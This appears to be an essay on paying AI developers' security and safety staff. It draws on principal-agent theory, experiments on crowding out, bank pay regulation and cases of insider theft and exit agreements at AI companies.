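- In an unannounced drill, the security team triggers an alarm on a training run and observes whether the person on shift follows the procedure. It learns most if the person can't tell the drill from a real alarm, but then the drill may also stop real work.
- In an internal attack exercise, a group of employees tries to copy a dummy file that resembles model weights. The employer records whether anyone notices, and how soon.
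- A log can show how many hours pass between an employee's change of job and the removal of the access she no longer needs. This measure is cheap and covers every case, but only if managers record job changes promptly.
- For peer checks, an experienced colleague rereads a random sample of approved code changes. Most samples will contain no serious flaw, so the colleague has to judge how thorough the comments were.

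Measures of this kind work better when staff know what the employer will test but not when. An engineer who knows the date of a drill needs to be careful only that day. The employer also has to pay for the testing. Good planted cases and realistic attacks take the time of skilled security engineers, who could otherwise be fixing real vulnerabilities.

The bonus should also go to the people whose work the test measures. An attack exercise tests a whole system, and one engineer may do everything properly while a colleague lets the attacker in. A team bonus is fairer in that case, but it weakens each member's incentive. Planted code changes can test one person at a time, so they may be well suited to individual bonuses.

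### Approving changes to the code that guards the weights

Under two-person approval, an engineer can spend two hours reading a colleague's change or approve it after a glance. The security team could secretly add ten faulty changes a year to her queue, each with a flaw that would let someone copy the weights, and pay her a bonus if she catches at least six. A separate control would have to block any of these changes she approved, so that a missed test never created a real vulnerability.

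Suppose a careful reader catches 80% of such flaws and a careless one catches 30%. The careful reader then has a 97% chance of earning the bonus, and the careless one about 5%. The employer would learn far more about a reader's care from ten planted changes than from decades without a theft. On these numbers the measure easily meets Holmström's test, and the employer could justify a substantial bonus.

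Suppose the careless reader learns to recognise half of the planted changes, perhaps because they come from an account that rarely submits code, arrive shortly before the end of a quarter, or repeat a type of flaw that colleagues have already described. She reads those changes closely and continues to glance at the rest. Her catch rate on planted changes rises to 65%, and her chance of earning the bonus rises from 5% to 75%, but she is no better at finding flaws in real changes.

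A reviewer could also catch every planted flaw by rejecting every change, but this would delay her colleagues and teach them to ignore her. The employer would therefore have to count her unfounded objections as well. But a penalty for objections that turn out to be wrong can discourage her from refusing changes she is unsure about, especially if the penalty is large, and those are the refusals the developer most needs. A better design might require a short written reason for each objection and ask an experienced colleague whether the doubt was sensible, though the bonus would then depend on professional judgement again.

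Planted changes can still be useful despite these problems. The security team can copy the style of real authors, vary the flaws and reuse real mistakes from the past. It can also compare how long reviewers spend on planted and ordinary changes of similar length, since a large gap suggests that reviewers have learned to recognise the tests. But the employer has to keep working to disguise the tests for as long as pay depends on the results, and a larger bonus gives staff more reason to learn to spot them.

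### What fake phishing messages measure

Simulated phishing is probably the most familiar planted test in security. The employer sends staff fake messages and records a failure when someone clicks the link or enters a password. The results are cheap to collect, frequent and available for each person, so they look like a good basis for a bonus.

The best evidence comes from a hospital system rather than an AI developer. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues ran ten simulated phishing campaigns on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to a control group, which got no training after a failure, or to groups that saw different training material when they clicked. Some of the material gave general advice, and some explained the warning signs in the message that had just fooled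 the reader. Some was static text, and some included questions for the reader to answer.

Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently employees had completed their compulsory yearly security course and how likely they were to fail. Most people who reached the training page spent a minute or less on it. Those who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

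The choice of message mattered much more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link about updating an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change in the vacation policy. A manager whose bonus depends on the failure rate would therefore gain far more from a message that is easy to spot than from any of the training in the study. More than half of the employees failed at least once over the eight months, so a bonus for a perfect record would have excluded them all, probably including many who were usually careful.

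Sending everyone the same messages would make comparisons fairer, but it would not remove random variation. If training lowered a team's failure rate from 10% to 8.3%, a gap as large as the one in the study, an employer would need about 4,500 results from each of the two teams it compares to detect the difference reliably. A team of 50 people who each receive ten messages a year produces 500 results a year, so the comparison would take nine years.

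However, the study tested training, and nobody in it earned money for a good score. A bonus might make people more attentive where a web page did not. It would also give them reasons to pass the test by other means. Engineers could write a mail filter that recognises the technical markings some testing services put in their messages. Staff could stop clicking on any link, including the ones they need for work. The first person to spot a test could warn everyone else, which a security team wants in a real attack but which distorts the individual scores.

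Phishing scores therefore seem a weak basis for individual bonuses, though a developer can use them to learn which kinds of message fool its staff. It could base pay on a measure that depends less on luck and on the choice of message, such as the share of accounts that require a physical security key. These keys will not work on a fake site, even when the user has been fooled. The security team can set this requirement, and an auditor can check it account by account.

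## The case for fixed pay and professional judgement

An employer that pays a bonus for every account that requires a security key will probably get more such accounts. But the engineer who earns the bonus will have less time to read code and think about odd alarms, work that no auditor can check item by item. Supporters of fixed pay conclude that where the most valuable work is also the hardest to measure, an employer should pay a good salary, offer no bonuses for measurable tasks, and let experienced colleagues judge the work.

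### Two tasks and one pool of attention

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) set out the economic argument for fixed pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why employment contracts often specify a fixed wage when economic theory predicted that employers would tie pay to results in most jobs. They argued that most jobs combine several tasks, so a bonus for one of them changes how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

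Suppose the engineer both ships software and takes care over its security. The model then has these parts:

- She spends s hours on shipping and c hours on care, which together are worth B(s, c) to the employer.
- The work costs her C(s + c) in effort. Only the total matters, so an hour of care is exactly as tiring as an hour of shipping.
- The employer sees an imperfect measure of each task. It pays a fixed sum F plus a rate on each measure, a for shipping and b for care, so her expected pay is F + a·s + b·c.
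- She chooses the hours that give her the most expected pay after subtracting the cost of effort. Luck in the measures makes the job less attractive to her, but it doesn't affect how she divides her hours.

An employee earns *a* for an extra hour of shipping and *b* for an extra hour of care, and both take the same effort. If *a* is larger than *b*, she earns more with every hour she moves from care to shipping, so she will spend no time on care. She will divide her time only if the two rates are equal. When the employer cannot measure care at all, *b* has to be zero, so she will spend all her time on shipping if it earns her even one cent. The employer gets care only if it sets *a* to zero as well.

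This helps the employer only if she still works when both rates are zero. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that she does, because people take some pleasure in work up to a limit and need extra pay only to go beyond it. On a fixed salary she works up to that limit and doesn't mind how she divides the hours, so she is willing to divide them as the employer wishes. If she disliked every hour of work, in the model she would do none on a fixed salary, while a bonus for shipping would at least get some software shipped.

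Their example was a builder who remodels a house. The customer can easily measure whether he finishes on time, but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. In Holmström's 1979 model, a bonus had the drawback of making pay depend on luck. Here a bonus does harm even when luck plays no part, because it leads the builder to put effort into speed instead of detail.

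### The same argument in numbers

Suppose the engineer is content to work 40 hours a week, and working x extra hours costs her $5x². An hour of shipping is worth $100 to the developer. The first ten hours of care are worth $300 each, and further hours of care are worth nothing. The last column of the table shows the value of her work minus the cost to her of the extra hours.

| Pay on top of a fixed salary | Hours of shipping | Hours of care | Value of the work | Cost of extra hours | Net gain |
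|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 10 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| $20 per hour of shipping | 42 | 0 | $4,200 | $20 | $4,180 |
| $100 per hour of shipping | 50 | 0 | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| $100 per hour of either task | 40 | 10 | $7,000 | $500 | $6,500 |

A bonus for shipping makes her work longer, but she stops spending ten hours a week on care, which is her most valuable work. Fixed pay beats even the $100 rate by $1,500. If an hour of care were worth less than $150, though, the extra shipping would more than make up for the lost care, and the developer should pay the bonus.

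The last row requires an accurate measure of care. In this example, that measure would add $500 a week compared with fixed pay, so the developer should spend no more than $500 a week on the drills and planted flaws needed to measure this one engineer's care.

In practice an extra hour of shipping seldom displaces a whole hour of care. Holmström and Milgrom also solved the case in which the tasks compete only partly and the employer can measure only shipping. The best rate on shipping is then

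a = (B_s − k · B_c) / (1 + r · σ² · (C_ss − k · C_sc)), where k = C_sc / C_cc

B_s and B_c are the values of a little more shipping and a little more care. C_ss, C_cc and C_sc measure how much harder an extra hour of one task makes a further hour of the same task or the other one, and k is how much care an extra hour of shipping displaces. The engineer's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measure, σ², make the rate smaller but cannot make a positive rate negative. If B_s is $100 and B_c is $300, the best rate falls to zero once an extra hour of shipping displaces 20 minutes of care. If the tasks help each other, as when good automated tests make releases both faster and safer, k is negative and the developer should pay more for shipping than it otherwise would.

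Holmström and Milgrom found some support for their model in earlier research on electronics firms. Firms that found it hard to measure what each salesperson sold tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents, who typically earn commission. Difficulty of measurement was the best predictor of that choice. However, the research does not show that the firms would have done worse with commissions.

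### Giving the tasks to different people

The model also implies that an employer with two similar workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives. For example, a developer could reward product engineers for launches and move their access reviews to security engineers on a fixed salary. Anthropic's temporary transfer of product engineers to security in 2026 had a similar effect while it lasted.

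Some tasks cannot be divided between two jobs. An engineer who approves a code change can read it quickly or thoroughly, and the developer cannot make one person responsible for speed and another for thoroughness. Separating jobs also turns one person's competing priorities into a conflict between two people. A product engineer whose bonus depends on a launch has a strong reason to press the security engineer to approve it, so the developer has to protect the security engineer from that pressure.

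Holmström and Milgrom also expected more rules in jobs with fixed pay. An employer that cannot reward care can still encourage it by forbidding other activities that compete for the worker's time. A developer might, for example, stop security engineers from taking on product projects in their spare hours but let salespeople on commission do much the same. Holmström and Milgrom saw the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement.

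### When payment displaces duty

In the multitask model, the engineer's willingness to be careful is fixed. Some psychologists and economists think payment can reduce it, so that people who did something out of duty or interest do less of it once they are paid for it. Economists call this crowding out.

In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) tested the idea on 160 students at the University of Haifa. Each student received 60 shekels for coming and had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test like those used for university admission. One group of 40 received nothing more, while the others received 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money for charity from door to door. The organisers told every pair that the cause was important, and promised some pairs 1% or 10% of what they collected.

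| Experiment | No payment for results | Small payment | Larger payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 50 | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekels each) | 34.7 (1 shekel each); 34.1 (3 shekels each) |
| Shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 (1%) | 219 (10%) |

In both experiments, a small payment produced worse results than none. Most of the other students, whose earnings depended on how well a test-taker or a collecting pair performed, did not expect this. Of the 53 in the test experiment, 46 gave up part of their own earnings so that their partner would get 0.1 shekels for each answer. Managers who design safety bonuses may make the same mistake.

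The evidence for the drop is weaker than the averages suggest. If the small payment made no difference, a gap as large as either of these would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Much of the gap in test scores came from students who hardly tried. With the small payment, 11 students scored below 16, compared with 6 who received no payment for results. Without those students, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, and chance could easily explain the gap. However, the ten most successful pairs of collectors with the 1% payment also brought in much less than the ten most successful pairs without it. In a reanalysis of the test data quoted by Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, students within the same pay group differed by as many as 34 correct answers. Choosing the right people may therefore matter more than the rate of pay.

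Whether a payment seems small depends on what else is at stake. Gneezy and Rustichini gave the example of a professor who is offered $200 a month to accept a smaller office and would have preferred no offer. An engineer whose stock pay runs to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year might react the same way to a $500 award for delaying a senior colleague's project. She would have risked a working relationship, and the amount would show her how little the company thought that was worth.

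Fines can also displace a sense of duty. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged parents 10 shekels for each child they collected at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals there rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. After the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, the average was nearly 19. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 9 and then 8 over the same periods.

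The researchers suggested that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels. A developer could accidentally give its staff the same kind of information. If it deducted $200 from the bonus of anyone who approved a code change without reading it, some engineers might decide that skipping the reading on a busy day was worth $200.

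Bénabou and Tirole (2003) gave a more general account of this in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*. An employer often knows more than the worker about how unpleasant a task is and how likely she is to succeed. It has most reason to offer extra money when it expects her to be reluctant, so she may treat the offer as bad news about the task or her own ability, which discourages her even as the money encourages her. Bénabou and Tirole concluded that incentives are then only weak encouragement in the short run and harmful in the long run. If the employer later withdraws the bonus, the bad news still discourages her, which would also explain why parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine was removed.

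The same two economists later added reputation as a motive, in a model summarised in AcaWiki's *Incentives and prosocial behavior*. People like to appear generous or principled to others and to themselves. When the company pays $10,000 for stopping a run, colleagues may wonder whether the engineer did it for the money, and she may value their respect more than the payment.

### How far the experiments carry

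Other evidence limits these claims. Online respondents asked to imagine being parents at such a day-care centre said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and would return to their earlier habits once it ended, though people may not act as they expect to. In a French city, fines for late collection did not have the effect seen in Haifa. That city explained to parents how lateness affected staff. It also set the fine according to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept the power to exclude a child, so parents had no reason to believe that a small fixed sum was the worst that could happen.

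Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests of crowding out. They found that typical experiments did not report a full set of performance measures, which might have revealed conflicting evidence. They also found that other differences between the groups might explain some of the results.

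None of these experiments involved AI developers or work in which a mistake could let someone steal a model. They still give a developer good reason to avoid token bonuses and small fixed penalties, and to explain any bonus it introduces. They are much weaker evidence against a large bonus for a task the developer can measure well, since the students who earned a shekel for each answer did better than those on fixed pay.

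### How banks pay the people who check them

Banking has gone furthest in writing rules for the pay of risk and control staff. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a trader's bonus could grow with the risks he took, and the bonus of the risk officer who was supposed to limit those risks might depend on the trader's profits. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, issued its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. They require banks to give risk and control staff independence and authority, and to pay them independently of the business areas they oversee and in keeping with their key role in the firm.

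Article 92 of the EU's 2013 directive on capital requirements requires banks to reward control staff for meeting the goals of their own function, whatever the results of the business they check. It also requires the board or its pay committee to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Under guidelines from the European Banking Authority, control staff's pay should be mostly fixed, and any bonus should not depend on the results of decisions they took part in, such as the approval of a new product.

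The rule about approvals applies naturally to an AI developer. A safety evaluator who has to clear a model before release should not earn more because it sells well. Her goals might include finishing agreed tests, explaining her doubts clearly and reporting problems early. The head of product launches would have no part in her review, and a board committee would approve the pay of the person who runs her team. A developer could make these changes without inventing a new measure of safety.

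Evidence that the pay rule itself makes banks safer is limited. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli rated the risk management of large American banks, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with better ratings before the crisis were less exposed to extreme losses. But the rating covered more than pay, and a bank's general caution may lead it both to pay its risk officer well and to avoid bad loans.

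### Fixed pay with equity left in place

If a developer adopted the bank rule but kept granting stock as usual, much of the problem would remain. Fixed pay works in the multitask model because nothing else rewards staff for shipping, but stock would still reward them for it.

Banks also link some control staff's pay to the bank's value. EU law requires banks to pay senior staff, including the heads of control functions, at least half of their variable pay in shares or similar instruments, with exceptions for smaller banks and smaller bonuses. This matters less at banks than at AI developers because control staff at banks receive mostly fixed pay.

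One solution is to fix the grant in dollars instead of shares. Suppose a security engineer is due 5,000 shares a year for four years, the share price is $100, and she blocks a launch. If the price then falls by 20% and stays there, she loses $400,000 on shares she has not yet received. If the developer had promised her $500,000 of shares each year, it would give her more shares at the lower price, and she would lose nothing on future instalments. She would still lose on any shares she had already received and kept.

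She would also miss out if the share price rose, and staff at AI developers have seen very large rises. A security engineer who watches product colleagues grow rich on share grants that started at the same value as hers may well move to product work or to another company. To keep her, the developer would have to offer a higher salary or a larger dollar grant, which makes it expensive to meet the Financial Stability Board's demand for pay that matches the role. A cheaper compromise is to restrict dollar grants to the few people who can block a release. One employee's equity hardly matters for a routine stop, as the earlier sums on the cost of a pause showed, and the developer gains more by changing who writes her review.

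### Bonuses that depend on a manager's judgement

Staff on fixed pay can still earn different amounts. A manager who has watched an engineer deal with several alarms may know that the engineer's judgement is good but be unable to prove it to a court. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy studied bonuses for this kind of work in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). In their model, the employer and the worker both see the worker's contribution, but no outsider can check it. The employer promises a bonus for a good contribution, but at the end of the year it can save money by claiming that the work was disappointing.

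The worker cannot enforce the promise, so the employer keeps it only for the sake of the future. If it breaks its word once, staff stop believing such promises and stop working for them. It therefore pays the bonus only if

bonus ≤ (yearly profit with trust − yearly profit without trust) / r

where r is the interest rate at which the employer discounts future profits. Suppose a security team is due $1 million in such bonuses, and its trust is worth $200,000 a year to the company after the cost of later bonuses. At a rate of 10%, that trust is worth $2 million, so the company pays. A manager who may leave soon cares less about later years. At a rate of 25%, the same trust is worth only $800,000, and breaking the promise becomes profitable.

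Rapid reorganisation is a problem for subjective bonuses at AI developers. A manager who promised in March to remember a difficult refusal may have moved to another team by the December review. An engineer who expects this will give such a promise little weight when a safety problem arises.

Formulas and judgement can also work together. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, a modest bonus tied to an imperfect measure can make a subjective bonus credible by reducing the amount that depends on trust. A very good measure makes the subjective bonus less credible, because an employer that can fall back on the measure has little to lose by breaking its promises, but security teams are unlikely to have a measure that good soon.

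The larger problem is that the model depends on managers being able to recognise a good contribution. They often cannot when the work is hard to verify, but they can judge whether an engineer asked sensible questions, knew the rules, and gave reasons that made sense at the time. A fair review would assess those reasons before the reviewers learned the outcome, because people who know an alarm was false easily persuade themselves that it was obviously false.

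Professional judgement leaves room for favouritism. A manager may reward colleagues he likes or who never cause him trouble, and these seldom include someone who refuses a senior researcher's request. A panel of experienced staff from outside the employee's reporting line can help, particularly if two members rate the same cases separately and the company checks how often they agree. The company can also commit a fixed sum to the team in advance and let the panel divide it. The company then saves nothing by calling the work poor, so staff have less reason to distrust its promise to pay, although they compete with each other for shares.

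Confidentiality makes such panels hard to run. If only four people may read the engineer's account of the flaw she fixed, her judges will be close colleagues whose work she may soon have to judge. The developer could clear one or two senior reviewers from elsewhere in the company, but each would be another person who could leak the details.

### People who do little without a bonus

Fixed pay works least well for people who don't care about the work. In the Haifa test, 4 of the 40 students on fixed pay answered no questions correctly, whereas nobody who earned 1 or 3 shekels per answer scored below 16. The students had no career or manager to worry about, so a developer's staff would probably behave better. But a security engineer who skips her reading is much harder to detect than a student who hands in a blank test.

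Gratitude for a generous salary will not necessarily make such people careful. In a field experiment reported in *For love or money?*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy secretly measured several kinds of effort by workers. Those who received a gift worked harder on what the employer could observe and less hard on what they thought it could not. An engineer grateful for her salary might likewise answer messages faster and read code less thoroughly.

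An employer with fixed pay therefore relies heavily on hiring conscientious people and dismissing those who are clearly negligent. It can also arrange the work so that a few careless people do less harm. Suppose one engineer in five approves code changes without reading them. If two engineers chosen at random must approve each change, about 4% of changes get no careful reader, compared with 20% if only one must approve. This assumes the two approvers act independently, which is false if each only glances at the change because they expect the other to read it.

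## The case for pay that can be lost later

A second approver does not stop an engineer who has decided to copy the weights and sell them. The threat of dismissal may not deter her much either, because another company would probably hire her at a similar salary. Supporters of deferred pay want the employer to hold back a large sum, which she receives only if nobody finds serious misconduct. The employer doesn't have to measure how careful she is, but it needs a reasonable chance of discovering wrongdoing. Deferred pay is therefore better suited to preventing theft and fraud than carelessness.

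### A bond against misconduct

The idea goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), who proposed it in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* as a way to stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. The government would pay them more than they could earn elsewhere and hold part of the money back. In the purest version, a recruit pays a fee on joining, receives the interest on it as extra salary each year, and gets the fee back as a pension. A recruit dismissed for misconduct loses the fee and any future interest. Few recruits could afford such a fee, so in practice an employer defers part of their pay instead.

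The threat of forfeiture outweighs a temptation if

p × S > b

where p is the chance that the employer detects the misconduct, S is what the employee would then lose, and b is what she would gain from it. Suppose an engineer has $6 million of unvested equity and a 5% chance of being caught. The threat is worth $300,000, so if she cares only about money, she turns down $250,000 for a copy of the weights and accepts $500,000. If the developer could also recover the bribe whenever it caught her, the limit would rise only to about $316,000.

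| Chance of detection | Largest temptation that $6 million outweighs | Stake needed to outweigh $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60,000 | $200 million |
| 5% | $300,000 | $40 million |
| 20% | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $4 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% deters her as much as another $18 million of unvested equity would. Better detection is likely to be cheaper, since one monitoring system can cover thousands of employees, while the developer would have to grant the extra equity to each of them.

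In theory, an employer could instead save money by monitoring very little and imposing a ruinous penalty on the few people it catches. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* traced this "burn them in oil" solution to the economist James Mirrlees, who showed in 1974 that it follows from some models of employment. One reason to avoid it is that investigators make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse one honest employee in a thousand each year, and the penalty is $6 million, each honest employee loses an average of $6,000 a year and may worry about the risk far more than that sum suggests.

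The formula also leaves out prison, disgrace and conscience, all of which strengthen the deterrent. But S counts only what she would lose because she was caught. If a rival promises to replace her lost equity, or she was about to give it up anyway, the threat is much weaker than the $6 million suggests.

### Rare and very large losses

A theft of model weights could cost a developer billions of dollars, and no employee could repay that. Economists call this limited liability. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) works out the best contract for someone who can make such losses less likely but whose efforts the employer cannot see. An earlier presentation of the model, *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008), gives industrial hazards, medical errors and bad bank loans as examples.

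The contract works like an account that records what the employer has promised but not yet paid. The balance grows while no losses occur. After a long enough period without a loss, the employer expands the activity, and if there are still no losses, it begins to pay out. As soon as a loss occurs, the employer reduces the balance and suspends payments. After further losses, it also stops investing and eventually shrinks the activity.

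The last step follows from limited liability. In the earlier example, the engineer who guards the weights alone was careful only if a theft would cost her at least $400,000 of promised pay. If a previous theft has left only $300,000 in her account, the threat of losing it is no longer enough to keep her careful. But the employer can take away a quarter of the systems she guards. Being careful then takes a quarter less effort, so the threat of losing $300,000 is enough again.

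For an AI developer, scaling down might mean keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access or postponing a larger model until several more years have passed without a theft. This would be hard while rivals were expanding. The developer would also have to reduce the engineer's balance even if it believed she had been careful, because the threat would not be credible if it made exceptions for bad luck.

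The model assumes that the employer learns of every loss. But the engineer may be the first to discover that someone has copied the weights, and if reporting it would cost her $400,000, she has a strong reason to keep quiet. This is a good reason for a developer to take away deferred pay only when it finds misconduct, not whenever a theft occurs.

### Deferral and clawback in banks

Banks use both grounds. Traders used to collect bonuses on deals that later failed, and after the 2008 crisis regulators made them wait. The EU's capital requirements directive, as amended in 2019, requires banks to hold back at least 40% of the variable pay of staff whose decisions can seriously endanger the bank, and at least 60% if the amount is particularly high. Banks must hold it back for at least four years, or five for the top managers of large banks, with exceptions for smaller banks and smaller bonuses.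 They must also be able to cancel or reclaim all of this variable pay, especially from people who took part in conduct that caused significant losses.

Since 2015, UK rules have allowed banks to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. For senior managers, a bank can extend this period to ten years while an investigation continues. The grounds are misbehaviour, a material error or a serious failure of risk management. The most senior managers used to wait up to eight years for the last part of a bonus, but in October 2025 regulators cut the wait to four years.

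Under such rules a banker can still have money at stake after leaving. Jes Staley stepped down as chief executive of Barclays in November 2021, and the bank froze his unvested awards. In October 2023 it cancelled bonuses and shares worth £17.8 million, after the UK's financial conduct regulator found that he had recklessly approved a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays could refuse to hand the money over. Clawing back pay is harder, since the employer may have to sue someone who has spent the money or moved abroad.

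It is hard to tell how much safer deferral has made banks, because regulators introduced it along with higher capital requirements and closer supervision. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that American banks whose chief executives held a lot of pensions and deferred pay relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better during the crisis. But, as with the ratings of risk management, a bank's general caution may explain both the form of pay and the better results.

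Experiments can separate the effect of pay from that of caution. In the Bank of England's *How do bonus cap and clawback affect risk and effort choice?* (2018), Harris, Mercieca and colleagues had volunteers choose between investments under different bonus schemes. People who could lose their bonus after a bad result generally took less risk than people with an ordinary bonus. The difference shrank when the bonus also depended on reaching a high target or beating other participants. Deferring pay may therefore reduce risk-taking less at a developer that still rewards staff mainly for beating its rivals.

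Another limit of clawbacks is that managers may switch to tactics the clawbacks don't cover. Chan, Chen and colleagues found in 2012 that American companies had to correct their published accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks for false figures. But in 2015 the same researchers found that managers at these companies had partly switched to other ways of improving reported profits, such as cutting useful spending.

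Longer deferral is not always better either. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank subject to such rules. Moderate deferral can make a manager more careful, particularly if she has good offers elsewhere. Very long deferral makes her less careful, because she values distant money so little that the bank finds it too expensive to motivate her. This is a significant concern for AI developers, whose staff may doubt that today's leading companies will still be leading in eight years.

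### Thefts by insiders at AI developers

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He took files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres, but the charges did not involve model weights. According to The Wire China, he first uploaded files to a personal account in May 2022, the same month he had a video call with the chairman of a Beijing start-up. In June the start-up offered him a job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. He later founded his own company, and in November 2023 an investment firm took a 7% stake in it. At the firm's standard price of $300,000 for such a stake, the other 93% would have been worth about $4 million.

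With a 5% chance of detection, Google would have needed to put about $80 million of pay at risk to outweigh a $4 million gain. That figure is rough, since the investment firm paid every start-up the same price and the company might soon have been worthless. Still, losing a mid-level engineer's stock will not easily deter a founder who hopes to become rich.

Google was slow to detect the theft. In early December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, its security staff noticed 66 files in Ding's personal account. Ding told an investigator that he had no other job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. By then he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Google investigated again about three weeks later, when an outsider told the company about a presentation Ding had given in Beijing.

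Security staff testified that Ding had copied text in a way that removed the labels their software looked for, and that this software recorded six million events a day. He had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while he was in China. Google could have noticed that his laptop and badge were in different countries. A simple automatic comparison of the two, if he had known about it, might have done more to deter him than several million dollars of extra unvested stock.

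In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the others (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

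The payment the court imposed equals about 3% of a $6 million equity holding, so forfeiture could be a much larger financial penalty for staff who hold that much. Prison and the end of a career may still frighten people more than any fine.

Ding's departure shows a weakness of ordinary vesting. He resigned on 26 December 2023 and already had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. An engineer who has decided to leave loses her unvested shares whether she steals or not, so those shares no longer deter her from stealing. Yet people about to join a competitor or start a company have some of the strongest reasons to take files with them.

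Staff who have sold their shares also have less to lose. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company, of copying confidential files on 25 July 2025. He had received $4.7 million for xAI shares two days earlier and received another $2.2 million that day. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted the copying in writing. These are only xAI's allegations. A judge dismissed its related suit against OpenAI in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, she found that xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received what Li presented, so the dismissal did not settle whether he had copied anything.

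If xAI's account is correct, a bank-style rule would have kept some of his money at risk. The company could have held back a third of the proceeds, about $2.3 million, until two years after he left, then released it automatically unless it had found a theft. Staff would dislike the wait, and a rival that paid at once could hire them more easily.

Some alleged thefts happen even later. Mondaq reports that Apple accuses a former engineer of keeping a company laptop when he left and later downloading confidential files. OpenAI in turn alleges that a former employee took files about an unreleased AI product to Apple (Berg 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

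In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a thumb-sized recording device that security staff had found behind a television in a conference room used by executives. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, not with theft, and his lawyer disputes the public account of the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that investigators recovered no files from the device's memory card. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A developer that could take his equity would have to decide whether to act on the accusation or wait for a verdict.

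Outsiders can tempt or pressure insiders with more than money. OpenAI has warned its staff that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them, and Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. A security consultant quoted in the article said spies may look for personal secrets to use as blackmail. Forfeiture may increase the risk of blackmail, because an employee who has committed one minor breach and fears losing her equity is easier to threaten than one who can safely admit the breach.

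### How the same threat can silence people

The strongest objection to forfeiture is that an employer can use it against critics as well as thieves. It deters critics more, because they are much easier to identify. An engineer with $6 million in equity who secretly copies the weights may face a 5% chance of losing it, an expected loss of $300,000. If she signs a public warning instead, her employer will know who wrote it. If she thinks there is an even chance that the company would then find a reason to take her equity, her expected loss is $3 million, ten times as much.

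OpenAI's exit agreements made this a public controversy in 2024. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and told the New York Times that he risked losing about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

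Sam Altman responded in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over this equity. Some departing employees had been given only seven days to sign complicated papers. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from share sales, which were almost the only way they could sell their equity.

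Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the promise not to criticise from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from existing promises, except where the company had made the same promise to them. In June it said that current and former staff would have equal access to share sales, according to CNBC.

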